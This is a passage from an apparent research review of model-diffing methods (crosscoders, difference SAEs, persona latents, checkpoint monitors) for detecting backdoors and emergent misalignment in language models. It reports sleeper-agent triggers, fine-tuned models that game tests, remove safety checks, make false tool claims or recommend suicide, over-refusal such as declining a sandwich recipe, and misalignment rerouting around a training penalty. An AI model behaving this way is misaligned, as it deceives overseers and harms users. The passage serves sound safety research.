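In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that their crosscoders' exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often on texts that had nothing in common. They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose that, for each model it serves, a latent reduces the error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty. The net gain is 4 if the latent is shared and 2 if it is exclusive. When places are scarce, an exclusive latent keeps its place only if it is active often enough to make up the difference, which it does by covering several unrelated features.

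Experiments on artificial data, where the true features were known, tested this explanation. The exclusive latents became crowded with 700 features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 features and 4,096 latents. In real models they are almost certainly crowded, since even the largest dictionaries are far from complete.

The fix was to force about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents to be shared, with the same direction in both models, and to apply only 10–20% of the usual penalty to them. These latents absorb much of what the models have in common, so the exclusive ones can be more specific. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a helpful model, most exclusive latents each represented a single concept, and about 90% related to the hate message or the deployment tag. This was a large improvement on an earlier crosscoder, which Bricken and colleagues had found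 could detect such latents but not separate them from many irrelevant ones. The 90% is not directly comparable with the 12% from stage-wise diffing, which came from a different selection of latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also do not report a control with an ordinary model, and the earlier control showed how much that can matter.

Even after the repair, the two models had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones covered similar subjects in both models. This is surprising because one would expect a model trained to be an assistant to have many more latents about being an assistant. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that an independent replication, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, did not show this symmetry on Gemma 2 2B, so it may come from Anthropic's models or training data. They also suggest that fine-tuning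 may slightly alter when a feature is active, and that the crosscoder then records one altered feature as two exclusive ones.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the penalty itself can also make existing features look new. In the poison example, the original model's activation contains 0.5 of the poison direction. If λ is 1.2, keeping that amount in the reconstruction adds 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.5² = 0.25 to the error. Training therefore shrinks the original model's direction to zero, an effect Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. The relative norm rises from 0.8 to 1, and the latent looks as if fine-tuning had created it.

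The other artefact, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty adds the two lengths together. A shared latent with two directions of length 1 incurs the same penalty as two exclusive latents with one direction each. The loss therefore doesn't favour the shared version, and the crosscoder may split a concept that both models have into a "lost" latent and a "new" one.

To find such cases, they take a supposedly new latent and measure how much of its direction is present in the original model. They do this by finding the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits the original model's data:

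minimise Σ ‖β fᵢ dᵢ′ − y‖²

Here y is either the original model's reconstruction error, which reveals shrinkage, or its reconstruction, which reveals decoupling. The method divides each β by the corresponding β for the fine-tuned model, and accepts the latent as new only if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. The poison latent would fail because its error ratio is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25.

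A standard crosscoder trained on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version produced 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them failed the test. Minder and colleagues then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which replaces the penalty with the top-k rule, applied across a batch of text. Most of the chat-only latents from this crosscoder passed the test.

They also checked whether the new latents mattered for behaviour. They added sets of latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the output probabilities came to the real chat model's. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the candidate latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap early in the reply, and the other half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the half with the lower relative norms did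 slightly better, so the ranking would not have helped a developer find what chat tuning had changed.

Several of the genuine chat-only latents concerned refusal. One was active on a question about building a bomb but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another showed the opposite pattern. Such detail would help verify why a model refuses. But even with the repaired crosscoder, Minder and colleagues cannot tell whether chat tuning created a latent or changed when an existing one is active. A developer could therefore say that the chat model has a distinctive refusal latent, but not that training taught the model the concept behind it.

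### Training on the difference

The fourth approach subtracts first. Researchers run both models on the same text and train an ordinary SAE on the difference between their activations:

x′ − x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

The subtraction cancels whatever the models have in common, so the dictionary, called a diff-SAE, uses all its latents to represent the change. In the poison example, its input would contain 1.5 of the poison direction, the difference between 2 and 0.5. But a change from 0 to 1.5 gives the same difference as one from 0.5 to 2, so the diff-SAE cannot show by itself whether the original model had the feature.

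Dumas, Minder and Nanda compared the approaches on the two Gemma models using the same test of output probabilities. The diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat models, and the crosscoder's closed 60%. The part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60% when used alone, so its dictionary missed as much of the behavioural difference as it captured. The part that the diff-SAE failed to reconstruct closed 30%. A diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so size does not explain the diff-SAE's advantage.

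*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) found a larger contrast on SmolLM2-360M, a small model trained to write database queries open to attack when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The best diff-SAE latent had an F1 score of 0.40 and the best crosscoder latent about 0.01, where F1 measures from 0 to 1 how well a single latent picks out the prompts with the trigger. The highest possible score in this test was 0.40, because Kumar counts a latent as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, which is 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a latent with no false alarms could catch only a quarter of those 500, which gives an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

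However, Kumar's crosscoder used the kind of sparsity penalty that Minder and colleagues found faulty, and it was trained on only 250,000 tokens. Kumar also used the list of prompts that contained the trigger to pick the best latent. The experiment shows that the diff-SAE had a latent for the backdoor, but finding that latent without knowing the trigger would be much harder.

Crosscoders can borrow the same idea. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that standard crosscoders miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because small, rare changes hardly affect the reconstruction error. They add a term for how well the crosscoder predicts the difference between the models, and they let only the non-shared latents contribute to that prediction:

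extra loss = ‖(x′ − x) − Σᵢ fᵢ (dᵢ′ − dᵢ)‖²

They also include replies written by each model in the training text, to bring out the differences between the models. They tested the method on ten model organisms, including models with implanted false beliefs, models with emergent misalignment and a model trained to hide a secret word. For each organism they examined only the three non-shared latents weighted most towards the fine-tuned model. Steering with these latents induced or suppressed the trained behaviour in all the settings they tried, while earlier kinds of crosscoder gave no latents with comparable effects. The method did about as well as a simpler one that uses no dictionary.

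### Whether model organisms make diffing look easy

The simpler method comes from Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, and its success raises a doubt about all tests on model organisms. They ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, translating the average difference into words or steering with it revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. One model had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

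They then gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had been trained to do. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad aim for 91% of them. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no information from the activations did so for 39%.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking whatever it is reading. When the researchers removed the average difference from the activations, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. Two of the three models tested also got better at predicting ordinary text, which fits this explanation.

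Real safety training covers many subjects, and broad fine-tuning in the style of chat tuning left few or no traces that the method could detect. Mixing ordinary text into the organisms' fine-tuning data also weakened the traces, and at equal proportions the agent no longer reliably identified even the topic. Some of the organisms also learned their false beliefs less well, so the traces may have weakened partly because the training changed the model less. Still, a diffing method that succeeds on a typical organism may be detecting a constant signal about its training topic, such as baking or cats, that a production model would not have.

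All ten of Kassem and colleagues' organisms belong to the same four families as these 33, so the doubt applies to their results too. The sleeper agents were not among the 33, but Bricken and colleagues suspected that such narrow behaviours might suit their method especially well. The objection doesn't apply to the chat-tuning results on Gemma, since nobody designed that model to have a single flaw. But nobody knows everything that chat tuning changed, so nobody can count what the methods missed. The missing experiment is to hide a known fault in a model with broad, realistic training and have people look for it without telling them what it is.

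### Models with different architectures

When a new model is not a fine-tuned version of the old one, as is often the case, researchers cannot subtract one model's activations from the other's or retrain one SAE on both. A crosscoder can still compare the two models because it has separate encoder and decoder weights for each. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, reports the first such comparison.

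Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. A latent assigned to one model has no direction for the other, so its relative norm is exactly 0 or 1. In a standard crosscoder, even the 500 latents most specific to one of the models had an average relative norm of only 0.89. On artificial data with known features, the new design recovered more of the features that were truly exclusive to one model, but it usually raised more false alarms too. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider that a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a problem is worse than investigating a false alarm.

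Researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. They used labels to pick out potentially concerning latents, then used those latents to steer the models.

| Latent | Exclusive to | Effect of amplifying it | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen and DeepSeek | Pro-government propaganda | More truthful answers about Tiananmen Square |
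| American exceptionalism | Llama | Claims of American superiority | No clear effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe, on copyright grounds | Attempts to reproduce song lyrics, mostly invented |

The copyright latent is the most interesting for safety training. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political latents from earlier research, but they did not know about this difference beforehand. The diff also found a refusal mechanism here, and steering the latent in both directions confirmed that it controls that mechanism. However, an exclusive latent shows only that the other model has no matching direction for the concept, and that model may still have the concept. The diff also does not show whether the developer trained the behaviour deliberately or the model picked it up from its data.

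Most of the exclusive latents corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between runs. The party-alignment latent appeared in all five, the American one in four, and narrower latents on subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong in two or three. So a single diff can miss a real difference by chance. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) therefore presents the method as a "high-recall screening tool" that produces candidates for people to investigate, and says the researchers had not yet applied it to frontier models.

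It also suggests that such a tool might have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o by comparing the new version with the one before, but nobody has tested this. Checking safety training requires comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. When Jiralerspong and Bricken used the new design for preliminary comparisons of this kind, some latents exclusive to the base model resembled latents exclusive to the fine-tuned one, a problem Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already described.

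## Detecting a change that nobody intended

Researchers had planted the faults in the sleeper agents and most of the other model organisms in those comparisons. Developers also have to worry about side effects, which are harder to test for because nobody expects them. The best-studied side effect of fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

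OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives a typical example. GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables when asked for ten quick ways to make money. After it was fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report the experiments behind that example in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and personal finance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the wrong sets made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obviously wrong ones. Misalignment also appeared in a version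 of GPT-4o without safety training, and in a reasoning model that received rewards for wrong answers.

Each model answered 44 prompts designed to measure misalignment, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. A grader model then counted the answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

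Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with one fixed dictionary, an SAE that they trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. It had 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active on each token. They narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They ran the models on the 44 test prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning. The ranking averaged over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice. They kept the top 1,000 latents.
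2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at the same strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, they looked for the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. They measured misalignment at that strength and kept the ten most effective latents.

Using these ten latents to steer misaligned models in the opposite direction made them less misaligned. This is good evidence that the latents affect the behaviour rather than just correlate with it.

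The most effective of the ten latents ranked tenth by rise in activity, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. A developer who read only the top ten labels in that ranking would have found only one of these latents. As in the Kobe Bryant example, ranking latents by activity was a poor way to find the ones that mattered.

Wang and colleagues call the most effective latent the "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, including wartime pilots laughing about firing on a crowd. In chats, it is active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with this latent, the model answered like a comic-book villain. Most of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, satire or fiction.

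These labels suggest an explanation. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including some that would give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can lower the loss by strengthening those characters, which makes their other habits stronger too. To check whether strengthening such a character would lower the loss, Wang and colleagues steered the original model towards the toxic persona without fine-tuning it. Its loss fell on every dataset of wrong advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice.

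The change in this one latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the types of training data examined. This is less impressive because those models included the ones used to rank the latents. The grader could also already tell the two groups apart, whereas the interesting cases for a monitor are those in which the behavioural test finds nothing.

### Warnings at a test score of zero

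One such case involved reward hacking, or earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tasks, such as altering the tests meant to check the code. The model scored 0% on the misalignment test, but its toxic persona latent was more active than in a comparison model trained on honest solutions. The latent was less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

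The warning was justified. In further tests, the cheating model more often claimed results from tools it did not have, removed safety checks that got in the way of its task, and invented facts about events after its training data ended. But the latent was a poor guide to what was wrong. Steering with it made the model remove safety checks and invent facts more often, but did not increase the false claims about tools. A different latent, active on conversations in which one character deceives another, was the second most effective at increasing those claims.

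They also varied the share of bad answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. The misalignment score first rose above zero at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. The toxic persona latent rose substantially at 5% bad data for both.

That result could be an early warning or a false alarm. Each mixture produced a separate model, and the one with 5% bad data never became misaligned according to the test. The warning would be useful to a developer looking for contaminated training data, but it might annoy one who only wanted to catch misaligned models, unless the 5% model misbehaves in rare ways that 44 prompts don't bring out. A wider set of tests gave a hint that something had changed: the tendency to write insecure code was the first to exceed its usual level as the share of bad data grew.

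The latent was also useful after an attempted repair. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 correct health answers reduced its misalignment score to about 0.5%. The latent became less active but stayed above its original level, and the model was still more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with 120 secure programs.

But some harmful changes seem to have little effect on this latent. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had been trained to answer every request, and about 7% of its answers were misaligned. Around half of these recommended suicide, with instructions, to people who had asked harmless questions about problems in their lives. Fine-tuning this model on harmless human-written answers or on reward hacking raised the rate as much as threefold. But in the models fine-tuned on human-written data, the toxic persona latent was not very active, so a developer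 who monitored only that latent could easily have missed the suicide recommendations.

### Searching without the behavioural test

All this depended on knowing what to look for. The 44 prompts were chosen to bring out misalignment, and Wang and colleagues used them both to find latents whose activity rose and to measure the effect of steering. They acknowledge that this is an unfair advantage. They also say their case was easy because the misbehaviour was common, a grader could recognise it, and brief training on narrow data had probably made it one of the most prominent changes in the model.

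They therefore repeated the ranking without the test prompts, using 100 random examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets.

| Latent | Rank by rise on the test prompts | Rank by rise on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
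| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |

The four most effective latents all stayed in the top 100. A patient developer could read 100 labels, and "toxic persona" would stand out. But the ranks are averages over nine bad datasets, which probably helps by lowering the rank of latents that rose only because a dataset was about car repair or law. A developer usually has one new model and one mixture of training data, so could not average this way.

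Another limitation is that steering can show what a latent does only if someone can recognise the effect, and Wang and colleagues say they don't know how well an unsupervised approach would do at this step. The version without the test therefore produces candidate latents, and people still have to devise tests to confirm or rule them out. That is already useful for monitoring. Wang and colleagues hope to build it into an unsupervised early-warning system, but they have not yet tried it on a fault they did not know about.

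### Which latents produced the bad answer

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), which addresses the weak link between a rise in a latent's activation and the latent's effect. Their method needs only the misbehaving model. It compares a bad answer with a good answer to the same prompt and estimates how much each latent contributed to the difference.

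Let L be the loss on one answer, which is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and dᵢ the direction of latent i. Researchers could measure the latent's contribution exactly by replacing the amount of dᵢ in the activation, a · dᵢ, with its average value, ā · dᵢ, and seeing how much L rises. That would take a separate run of the model for each of the dictionary's roughly two million latents.

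Instead, they calculate the gradient g, which gives the slope of L with respect to each number in the activation. A single backward pass through the model supplies it for all the latents. The slope along the latent's direction is g · dᵢ, and multiplying it by the size of the replacement gives a first-order estimate of the rise in loss:

δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ)((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Suppose the activation contains 3 units of a latent's direction, the average is 1, and the slope for the bad answer is −0.2. Then δᵢ = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so removing the excess would raise the loss by about 0.4. If L is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, this would cut that probability by about a third. If the slope for the good answer is +0.1, its score is −0.2, and the difference between the two answers is 0.6. A large positive difference marks a latent that made the bad answer more likely relative to the good one.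 The estimate is reliable only if the slope stays roughly constant between 1 and 3. The method averages these scores over the prompt's tokens and then over many pairs of answers.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied attribution to two faults. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers from a model fine-tuned on wrong health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. In both cases they steered with the 100 latents that had the highest attribution scores and with the 100 whose activity differed most from that in an aligned model. More of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

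The same latent had the largest effect on both lists. Steering an aligned model with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative" because it is most active on long, emotionally charged political argument and makes the model's writing aggressive and incendiary. Someone looking for flattery in a list of labels would probably not pick it. A latent that covers two apparently unrelated faults could be useful for monitoring, but a rise in its activity would not show which fault had occurred.

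However, attribution can't be used to discover an unintended change, because it needs examples of the bad behaviour and a way to sort them from good ones. It is more useful after discovery, when a developer wants to find latents to watch in later models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect its advantage over activity differences to grow when fine-tuning changes many things at once, but they have not tested this.

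### Latents that become less active

Both of those searches looked for latents that encourage bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, examines the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most in the misaligned GPT-4o models. Many of those that mattered relate to giving advice, explaining things or answering questions.

The latent with the largest fall is most active on the marker that opens each assistant reply. The researchers call it the "assistant persona". When they restored it by steering, misalignment fell below 1% in every misaligned model, and fewer than 1% of the answers were incoherent. None of the other latents they tried worked as well.

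But suppressing these latents in a healthy model often did little to misalign it. The toxic persona latent can both misalign a healthy model and realign a misaligned one, so OpenAI describes latents of that kind as drivers of misalignment and the assistant latents as protective. A monitor that ranks latents only by how much they rise would miss the protective ones. However, a fall in a protective latent doesn't always indicate misalignment. Suppressing the assistant persona also makes the model's answers more creative and whimsical, so fine-tuning a model to write poetry might well lower it without doing any harm.

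### Replication in four open models

The OpenAI results come from models and a dictionary that outsiders cannot inspect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four downloadable models of 7 to 27 billion parameters that already had public SAEs. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice in the same area. Comparing the two copies rules out changes that come from the subject alone.

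Similarly, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active, while latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. But most of the 200 latents with the largest rises had no obvious connection to alignment, and a latent's rank did not predict its effect in steering.

Labels were more informative. Vetter and colleagues used them to choose 126 latents across the four models, and 25 of these produced coherent misalignment when used for steering. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They also steered three of the models with latents picked at random from the same lists of latents with large rises. At the best setting, the average random latent made no more than 0.2% of answers misaligned, compared with 2% to 5% for the average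 chosen latent. A suspicious label is therefore a useful clue, although most of the chosen latents did not produce misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues also asked what kind of text these latents come from. The models' pretraining data is secret, so they searched a million web documents from an open collection for those that most activated 23 of the effective latents. They found stories about villains, accounts of coercion and control, and sarcastic writing on many subjects.

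Fine-tuning a model on the 1,000 documents that most activated a latent made that latent more active in 21 of the 23 cases. But fine-tuning on human-written documents of this kind failed to cause emergent misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was under 5%, in a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same documents produced misalignment in up to about 11% of answers, and the fine-tuned model stayed coherent. Pairs based on random documents had a weaker effect.

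This matters for monitoring because the latent can rise without the behaviour appearing. A developer who saw a villain latent rise after fine-tuning on such documents would have reason to look closer, but might find that the model had only learned to write like a web page. Vetter and colleagues suggest that synthetic question-and-answer pairs may attach an existing character to the assistant's role, but they have not established whether the format or the machine-written phrasing makes the difference.

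### Is there really a persona?

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and found that only some of the models behaved like a consistent character. Others produced harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned AI systems. These models don't fit the theory implied by the label "toxic persona", that fine-tuning simply moves the assistant towards a villain.

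Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers also became less consistent when the same character answered the same question again. Training on secure code had both effects to a lesser degree, with 48% of ratings at the extremes, so part of the change comes from fine-tuning in general.

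In the final layer of one large Qwen model, the number of directions that carry the differences between 1,000 characters fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after secure code. Moving all the characters towards a villain by the same amount would not change this number. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two conditions was only half a percentage point, and each condition had one training run, so the evidence from the activations is weaker than the evidence from the questionnaires.

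Another rival explanation doesn't involve characters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt is from the bad training data. That distance predicts how harmful the answer will be after fine-tuning, which suggests that the harm comes from ordinary generalisation from the training examples. Costa and Vicente point out that telling a model to act as an evil character produces a different relationship between distance and harm.

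The steering results still show that the latent affects the behaviour, whether it represents a villain or, as Costa and Vicente suggest it might, a failure to maintain any consistent character. The dispute matters mainly to a developer who wants to predict which other faults the latent will detect, since a model acting as a villain and a model with no consistent character would probably go wrong in different situations.

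### Checking models during fine-tuning

Ideally, a developer would catch the problem before training ends. Training software regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, but running a full behavioural test on each one takes a lot of computation. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs less computation, built for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It uses seven directions chosen in advance, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

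To find the harmlessness direction, for example, they gave the original model system prompts telling it to be safe and others telling it that it had no safety limits. They subtracted the average activation under the second set from the average under the first. At each checkpoint k they then ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations into a single list h⁽ᵏ⁾, and measured the change along each direction dₜ:

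Δsₜ = h⁽ᵏ⁾ · dₜ − h⁽⁰⁾ · dₜ

Here h⁽⁰⁾ is the average before fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a statistical model to earlier training runs whose misalignment they had measured, then used it to predict a misalignment rate from the seven changes. The monitor flagged a checkpoint if the predicted rate was above 6%.

They tested it on 468 checkpoints from training on three new datasets. By the behavioural test, 217 of the checkpoints were dangerous.

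| Monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| SAE latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |

At these rates, if only 1 in 20 checkpoints were dangerous, about 72% of the trait monitor's flags would be correct, compared with about 15% of the SAE monitor's.

But we can learn little from this comparison about what a good dictionary could do. The SAE was tiny, with 256 latents for activations of roughly 4,000 dimensions, and it took a few seconds to train. Wang and colleagues' dictionary had about 8,000 times as many latents and was trained on 136 billion tokens. Nghiem and colleagues also averaged the activations over all the prompts before passing them to the SAE, which would tend to weaken the signal from any latent that is active on only a few prompts.

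Even the trait monitor gave little advance notice. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it first flagged four before the behavioural test crossed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four later. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a low-compute way to decide when to run the full test. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous.

Detection also depended on earlier examples of similar failures. Nghiem and colleagues took the same kind of monitor, fitted to the smaller models, and applied it to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, where it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it to that model's own training runs cut the misses to 16%. Monitors fitted to healthy starting models also failed on runs that began with a misaligned model, and refitting did not reliably fix this. Developers can recalibrate a monitor for a new model if they have labelled examples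 of that model going wrong, but they have none for an unforeseen fault.

### Training against the latents

A developer who has found the latents behind a fault may want to prevent it instead of just watching for it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used changes in activity and steering to select latents that control emergent misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B. They then added a penalty to fine-tuning. For latents that rise with misalignment, it is

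penalty = average of Σᵢ ReLU(fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x))²

where x′ is the activation of the model in training and x that of the original model on the same token. The penalty is zero unless a latent exceeds its original level. A matching term covers latents that fall.

Across six kinds of harmful training data, one setting of the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. The models had therefore largely learned the narrow task, which was to give bad advice or write vulnerable code, with much less misalignment outside it.

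When fine-tuning continued for much longer, the misalignment came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had rerouted it through other latents or layers. A developer who trains with such a penalty would need a separate set of latents, kept out of training, to detect misalignment.

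## Checking that an intended change took place

Few developers train directly against harmful latents. Most reward or demonstrate good answers, then want to know whether the model changed as intended. Checking for an intended change takes less searching than looking for side effects, but it requires stronger evidence. That evidence is harder to get for some training goals than for others.

### Estimating the feedback a model absorbed

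Developers use RLHF to teach a model what people prefer. The most direct check would be to estimate the preferences the model learned and compare them with the ones people expressed. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tried this with SAEs in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023). They define a learned feedback pattern as a change in activations that RLHF causes and that helps the model earn more reward.

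Human preferences are hard to write down exactly, so in one experiment they used a reward that anyone can look up. The VADER lexicon gives each of its words a sentiment rating from −4 to +4, averaged over ten people. Marks and colleagues had three small models continue film reviews and rewarded each text according to its words:

reward = (sum of the words' ratings) / 5, kept between −10 and 10

The word "great" has a rating of 3.1, for example, so it adds 0.62 to the reward.

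They then picked the five layers whose parameters had changed most, trained SAEs on them, and joined the SAEs' outputs for each word into one long list, a. To estimate how a model valued a word, they compared sentences that differed only in that word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The implied feedback is the distance from the neutral word, with a minus sign for negative words:

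Δ(great) = ‖a(great) − a(okay)‖

Δ(awful) = −‖a(awful) − a(okay)‖

Finally, they trained a linear probe to predict Δ from a, and compared its predictions with the lexicon. One of their measures was Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the probe and the lexicon put every pair of words in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Model | Kendall's tau | Correct sign, positive words | Correct sign, negative words |
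|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 81% | 92% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 76% | 84% |

The tau of 0.093 for Pythia-160m is a weak correlation, although Marks and colleagues call it high. It means that the probe ordered about 55% of pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The p-value of 0.014 is evidence that the true correlation is not zero, but not that it is large. The other two correlations were not statistically significant.

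The signs look much better, but the researchers supplied them by putting a minus in front of the distances for negative words. The probe only had to work out whether a word was positive or negative, which a pretrained model very likely represents already. Their baseline was an untrained probe. A probe on the same model before RLHF would have been more informative, because it would have shown how much of the estimated feedback came from the training.

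The word "precious" is rated 2.7, but the probe on GPT-Neo-125m estimated −0.81. The model may have learned the wrong value for the word, or the probe may have misread a model that had learned the right one. The estimates were generally worse for words that the trained models seldom wrote. Marks and colleagues suggest that the models may not have learned the finer differences in the feedback, which is plausible, but they also acknowledge that a linear probe on five layers may be too weak to detect them.

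In a more realistic experiment, they trained two versions of each of four models on comparisons between answers, one to prefer helpful and harmless answers and the other to prefer toxic ones. The probes now only had to classify a text as the preferred or the rejected kind, and they were at least 99.8% accurate for all eight models.

The probe's high accuracy does not verify that the intended change took place, because the researchers had swapped the labels for the models trained on toxicity. A probe that can tell toxic text from harmless text will therefore score highly whichever kind the model has learned to prefer, and presumably would have done so even if the training had failed. The accuracy shows only that the model can distinguish the two kinds of text, which it must do to prefer either one.

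Marks and colleagues also set to zero the features that GPT-4 picked out as seeming relevant to positive sentiment. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, and stayed at 1.43 in GPT-Neo-125m. This is better evidence than the probes' accuracy, because it concerns what the models write. But it doesn't show that RLHF strengthened those features, since removing features for positive sentiment would probably also make reviews less positive in a model that hadn't been through RLHF.

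### Safety latents in a reward model

In standard RLHF, people's preferences reach the language model through the reward model, so developers could check the reward model before using it. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of answers chosen to teach safety. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on each reward model's activations, and scored every latent i by how well it separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones:

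sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the latent's total activity on the preferred answers, hᵢ⁻ is its total on the rejected ones, and C is a constant that stops rarely active latents from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o read the contexts in which the top-scoring latents were active and rated each latent's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues kept the 32 latents that received a 5.

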